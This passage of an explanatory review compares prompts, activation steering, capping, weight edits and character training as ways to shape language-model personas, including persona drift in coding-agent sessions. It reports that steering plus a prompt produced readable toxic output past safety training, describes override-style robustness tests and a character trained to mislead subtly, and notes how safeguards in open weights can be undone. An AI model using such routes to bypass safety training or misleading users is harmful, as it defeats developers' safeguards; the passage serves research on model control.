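Heyman and Vandeputte's replacement for the prompt chooses the size of the push at each token:

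h ← h + α × max(w · h + b, 0) × z

z is the steering direction, α sets the overall strength, and w and b determine how strongly each token is steered. Suppose z is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 1. If w · h + b is 3 at the start of a sentence, the push is (1.8, 2.4). If it is −1 in the middle of a word, the push is zero. Activation capping uses the same max function, but its push depends on a fixed threshold along the steering direction itself, whereas this method learns a separate w to determine where to steer.

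The researchers trained w, b and z so that the steered activations matched those under the prompt. They used only answers in which the prompt had worked and the text was coherent. They then tested the interventions on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and compared them with prompting at the same average coherence. The average trait scores out of 100 were:

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
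|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to copy the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-by-token copy, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to copy the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-by-token copy, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the push by token clearly helps when the intervention is limited to one layer, but a constant push does almost as well when all layers are available. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a constant push makes the activations less like those under a prompt at the layer where it is applied, but that later layers partly redistribute its effect to the right tokens, which may explain why it does so well across all layers.

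The all-layer copy also beat prompting on Wu and colleagues' benchmark, where the researchers tested it at one of the two original layer settings for each model. It scored 0.871 against prompting's 0.731 in the 2B model and 1.120 against 1.075 in the 9B model, although the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant. HyperSteer, a 2025 method in which a separate network produces an intervention for each request, had already scored slightly higher than prompting on the same tests, with 0.742 and 1.091. A single constant vector trained to copy the prompt scored 0.903 at one layer of the 9B model, compared with 0.322 for the mean-difference vector. The original gap therefore depended heavily on how researchers computed the vectors.

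These copies can't replace prompts altogether, because making one requires a prompt that already works. The persona tests measured how well an intervention brings out a bad trait in a normal model, so the results are little evidence of how well it would keep a good character in place while a user tries to change it.

### Using both at once

Instructions still have the advantage when they contain details. "Write three sections" specifies a number, which a vector for "write in sections" does not encode. Heyman and Vandeputte tested formatting instructions like this on four models. Average accuracy was 72% with the prompt alone, 62% with a token-by-token intervention at one layer, and 88% with both. Average coherence fell from 87 with the prompt alone to 84 with both.

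Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, also found that combining steering with prompting worked best for summaries. They used 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters to summarise messenger chats, news articles and scientific papers. They tried to control the topic, sentiment, reading difficulty and toxicity of the summaries with a mean-difference vector, an extra sentence in the prompt, or both.

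In the smallest Llama model, steering could shift sentiment more than prompting. The model's news summaries normally had a sentiment score of −0.08, on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt that asked for an optimistic view raised this to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. This advantage shrank in the larger models, where prompting and steering were about equally effective. The result is therefore less useful to a company with a large model, which would get similar control from a prompt with almost no loss of quality.

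Strong steering made the models add invented facts to the summaries that suited the requested tone, such as happy events that were not in the article. Even stronger steering made them repeat the same few words. Braun and colleagues also tried steering only the tokens whose projection was below that of an average positive example, which resembles capping. In Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage but also made the steering less effective.

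Combining steering with a prompt let the researchers use a lower steering strength. In Gemma 3 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 did alone. At high strengths, however, the combination damaged the text more than steering alone did. It also made safety training easier to overcome. With steering alone, the models' summaries became toxic only when they were also close to nonsense, but adding a prompt produced readable toxic summaries in a 3B Llama model.

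The weight edit meant to reduce sexist answers also worked better when combined with a prompt, so a developer may have little reason to use only one method.

### Persona drift in real coding sessions

Summaries and single questions are a poor test of whether a persona lasts. *ContextEcho* measures persona drift in 57 sessions of real work donated by 29 people. The sessions used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. Most involved software, and a few involved writing or research.

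To measure drift, the researchers copy a conversation up to a certain point, add an unrelated question to the copy and discard it after the reply. The original session is unaffected. Five questions form the main test, including "What's your favorite programming language and why?" and whether the model gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores each reply from 0, for a personal answer without any hedging, to 3, for an answer with the usual disclaimers about being an AI. The researchers then repeat the questions after meaningless filler text of the same length:

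drift gap = (mean score after filler) − (mean score after the real session)

A positive gap means real work has moved the model away from its usual manner. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after a coding session, a gap of 0.83.

The team compared 23 models from ten organisations at up to 12 points in one very long Claude Code session. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the models. Neither a model's developer nor its use of reasoning before answering predicted whether it would drift. Questions about identity, such as "Who are you?", produced very small gaps, and factual questions, such as the capital of France, produced essentially none. Most of the change was in how readily the models expressed preferences and talked about their relationship with the user.

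A small gap can mean two quite different things:

| | Score after filler | Score after the session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Llama kept giving disclaimers after the session. Opus 4.1 rarely gave them even after filler, so this measure could show little drift in that model. A model whose developer wants it to discuss its preferences openly would score badly even if it had not left its default persona.

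Drift also began early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step of the session, and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same gap by step 25. Compaction, in which the agent replaces old parts of the conversation with a summary, made almost no difference across 169 cases. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had about the same effect as the real history. The models therefore seem to respond to the general character of agentic work rather than drift slowly over thousands of steps. Imitation may explain some of the differences between models, since all 23 read a session in which Claude had written the replies.

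The size of the drift depends heavily on the judge. The main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165 across all 57 sessions. Five judges gave averages between −0.116 and 0.166, and their consensus was 0.037, about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed more about which models drifted most. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B had a much clearer gap of 0.469, positive in every session, though a different judge scored it.

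In September 2026 the team added three newer models, tested on ten sessions. GPT-6 had a gap of 0.01, and Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16. Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap in the study, at 1.20. Opus 4.8 had scored only 0.04 on the same kind of test, so a developer can't assume that a new version will be as stable as the last.

### A reminder of 78 tokens

The researchers tried to reverse the drift by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens into the conversation. In the first message, the user tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. In the second, the user asks for commands on one line and gives an example. Each message is followed by a prewritten reply from the assistant. The exchange raised scores to near the maximum on nearly all the models.

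To find out which part mattered, the team tested several insertions on Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions:

| Inserted text | Mean score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Request for short note headings | 1.90 |
| Request for unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Request for numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The 78-token reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

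Even a request to convert kilometres to metres moved the model part of the way back, so the reminder works partly as a general reset that interrupts the style of the session and prompts a tidy answer. The reminder also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted. Its content still accounts for most of the gain, but this is less impressive because the reminder states that the model has no preferences, and the judge then gives full marks for denying preferences when asked about them.

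The reminder's content made no clear difference on formatting tasks, where the reminder doesn't supply the answer. Sonnet 5 followed four strict output formats 82.1% of the time after a session, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the unit conversions. Drift can make a model ignore such rules. When asked for a single command with no introduction, several models gave much longer replies after a coding session than after filler. But the session helped when the models continued a coding task with tools, because it contained relevant file names and error messages.

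The reminder was also less effective in the system prompt than in the conversation, where four Claude models each scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher. A recent exchange may influence a model more than an instruction thousands of steps earlier. The conversational reminder's effect showed no decay over 20 further turns in Sonnet 4.5 and was still strong about 100 messages later in Sonnet 5. Restating the user's original goal had a weaker effect that faded. The users in these turns were not trying to argue the model out of the reminder.

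### Steering the same drift

*ContextEcho* also tried to undo the drift by editing Qwen3-32B's activations along the Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues had published. It measured the projection on the axis with and without the coding session, then added a multiple of the difference back at every token. If the projection was 6 in a fresh conversation and 4 after the session, a strength of 1 would add 2. It tested strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 at layer 32, the middle of the model.

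Steering restored the projection, but the replies did not recover their usual manner. As the projection rose, the judge's score fell by 0.24 points. The correlation between the two was −0.80, but it appears to rest on only the four steering strengths. With four points, a correlation that strong in either direction arises by chance a third of the time. The results suggest that steering failed to help, but they are not good evidence that it made the replies worse.

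Maczan's experiments had already suggested that the projection is a poor measure of the persona, and this result supports that. Steering the model along the axis doesn't necessarily make it go back to saying it has no preferences.

The result is much weaker evidence against activation capping. The team used a constant push at one layer, while the published caps for this model act on eight later layers and only when the projection is low. They did not check whether stronger steering made the text less fluent. They also measured the model's manner, such as whether it said it loved Python, while Lu and colleagues designed their caps to prevent harm, such as helping criminals or encouraging isolation. A fair comparison would need to give the model the 78-token reminder partway through a persona-based jailbreak or a distressing conversation, and run the caps on the same conversations.

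### Training the character into the weights

Character training is another way to make a persona independent of the prompt. Companies have used it for years, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained 11 characters, including poetic, sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

Character training begins with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answers a set of questions in character, with the constitution as its system prompt. The model in training answers the same questions without the constitution. Preference training then makes the first kind of answer more likely and the second kind less likely. Since the constitution is never in the trained model's own prompt, the model has to learn the character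 as its default. Inoculation prompting relies on the reverse effect, in which keeping the request for a trait in the training prompt makes the model less likely to learn that trait as its default.

In the next stage, the model writes 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a long biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on these texts, which contain details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

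Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly each character held by adding instructions, such as one telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer in line with its "real identity". A classifier then predicted the character from the reply. Characters set by a system prompt often gave way to the ordinary helpful assistant. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training was the most robust on average. Telling a model to be itself is the right test of a default persona, which is by definition what remains when the role-play stops, but it is an easy test for a trained character because the model can obey and stay in character.

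In another test, which resembles drift more closely, the original model answered a question in its normal voice, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The earlier answer pulls the model back towards its old persona. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the training stage that used self-written data, the scores were only 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

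Maiya and colleagues also had a judge choose the more coherent of two replies:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character training preferred to a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Character training preferred to steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the training answers, so it may have favoured a style close to its own. The steering used ordinary trait vectors, which were hard to tune and sometimes produced shouting or endless compound words. An intervention trained to copy a prompt's effect might have come closer to the results of prompting.

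The training changed which traits the models chose to express, as well as their tone. In a separate test, the researchers let each model choose which of two traits to express, without naming its choice, and ranked about 150 traits from 25,000 such choices. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three had learned the loving character. The models had become more alike even in traits that were not in the constitution.

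Maiya and colleagues report that their method had little effect on general ability, except with the malicious character, whose constitution asks for subtly misleading answers. Their results mostly support this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also fell from 54.7% to about 48% with both benevolent characters they tested. The study covered only small models and short exchanges. The method made the malicious character hard to dislodge too.

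### Practical differences

The methods also differ in who can use them and who can undo them:

| | Prompt or reminder | Steering or capping | Weight edit | Character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the conversation | the running model's activations | the weights | the weights, training data and computing power |
| Running cost | extra tokens to process | extra code at every step | none | none |
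| Precision | exact instructions, followed unevenly | adjustable strength, with side effects | fixed strength, with side effects | a whole character at once |
| Can outsiders read it? | yes, if they can see the text | only through experiments | only through experiments | the constitution, if published |
| Resistance to contrary text | weak for system prompts, little tested for reminders | varies by model | promising in short tests | strongest in the one direct comparison |
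| How someone with the weights can undo it | delete the text | remove the code | restore the old weights or retrain | restore the old weights or retrain |

Ostermann and colleagues rate adaptation methods based on what published studies commonly report. They rate steering with mean-difference vectors above prompting for reliability and precision, but below it for ease of use and for how well several changes combine. The precision rating seems generous. Several studies have since found that steering one trait changes many others, and a prompt can specify details, such as formatting, that a single vector can't express.

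The choice between steering and prompting usually depends more on access to the model than on computation or prompt length. Steering requires software that gives access to the activations, and customers of a closed model usually have only the prompt. Steering adds little computation. A 78-token reminder is trivial in a coding session, though a long system prompt takes up space in every conversation.

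The strongest argument for instructions is that people can read them. A user or regulator who sees a system prompt can judge whether it contains objectionable instructions. They would learn nothing from reading a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers, and a company could label it "helpfulness" even if it also makes the model flattering. A constitution is readable, but it describes what the developer wanted. As Lambert points out in *An Introduction to Character Training*, a company can publish an excellent specification and put little effort into making its models follow it.

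Whether an edit should be easy to reverse depends on who holds the weights. Prompts and steering suit a developer who wants to be able to remove a harmful side effect within minutes of discovering it. If the developer releases the model openly and wants its safeguards to last, changes to the weights are the better choice. Even those are easy to undo if the unedited version is also public, as it was for all three models that Maiya and colleagues trained.

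The public has used at least one steered model, a version of Claude that Anthropic released for a day in 2024 after turning up a single feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked for a love story, Golden Gate Claude would write about a car longing to cross the bridge. The release was a demonstration, and public accounts of how Anthropic shapes its regular products describe training. According to Lambert, the company added character training with Claude 3 and later trained its models on a long document about who Claude should be. Lambert also says that most of what leading companies do to shape their models' character was still unpublished in mid-2026, so these accounts are weak evidence about whether any of the companies also edit activations or weights directly.
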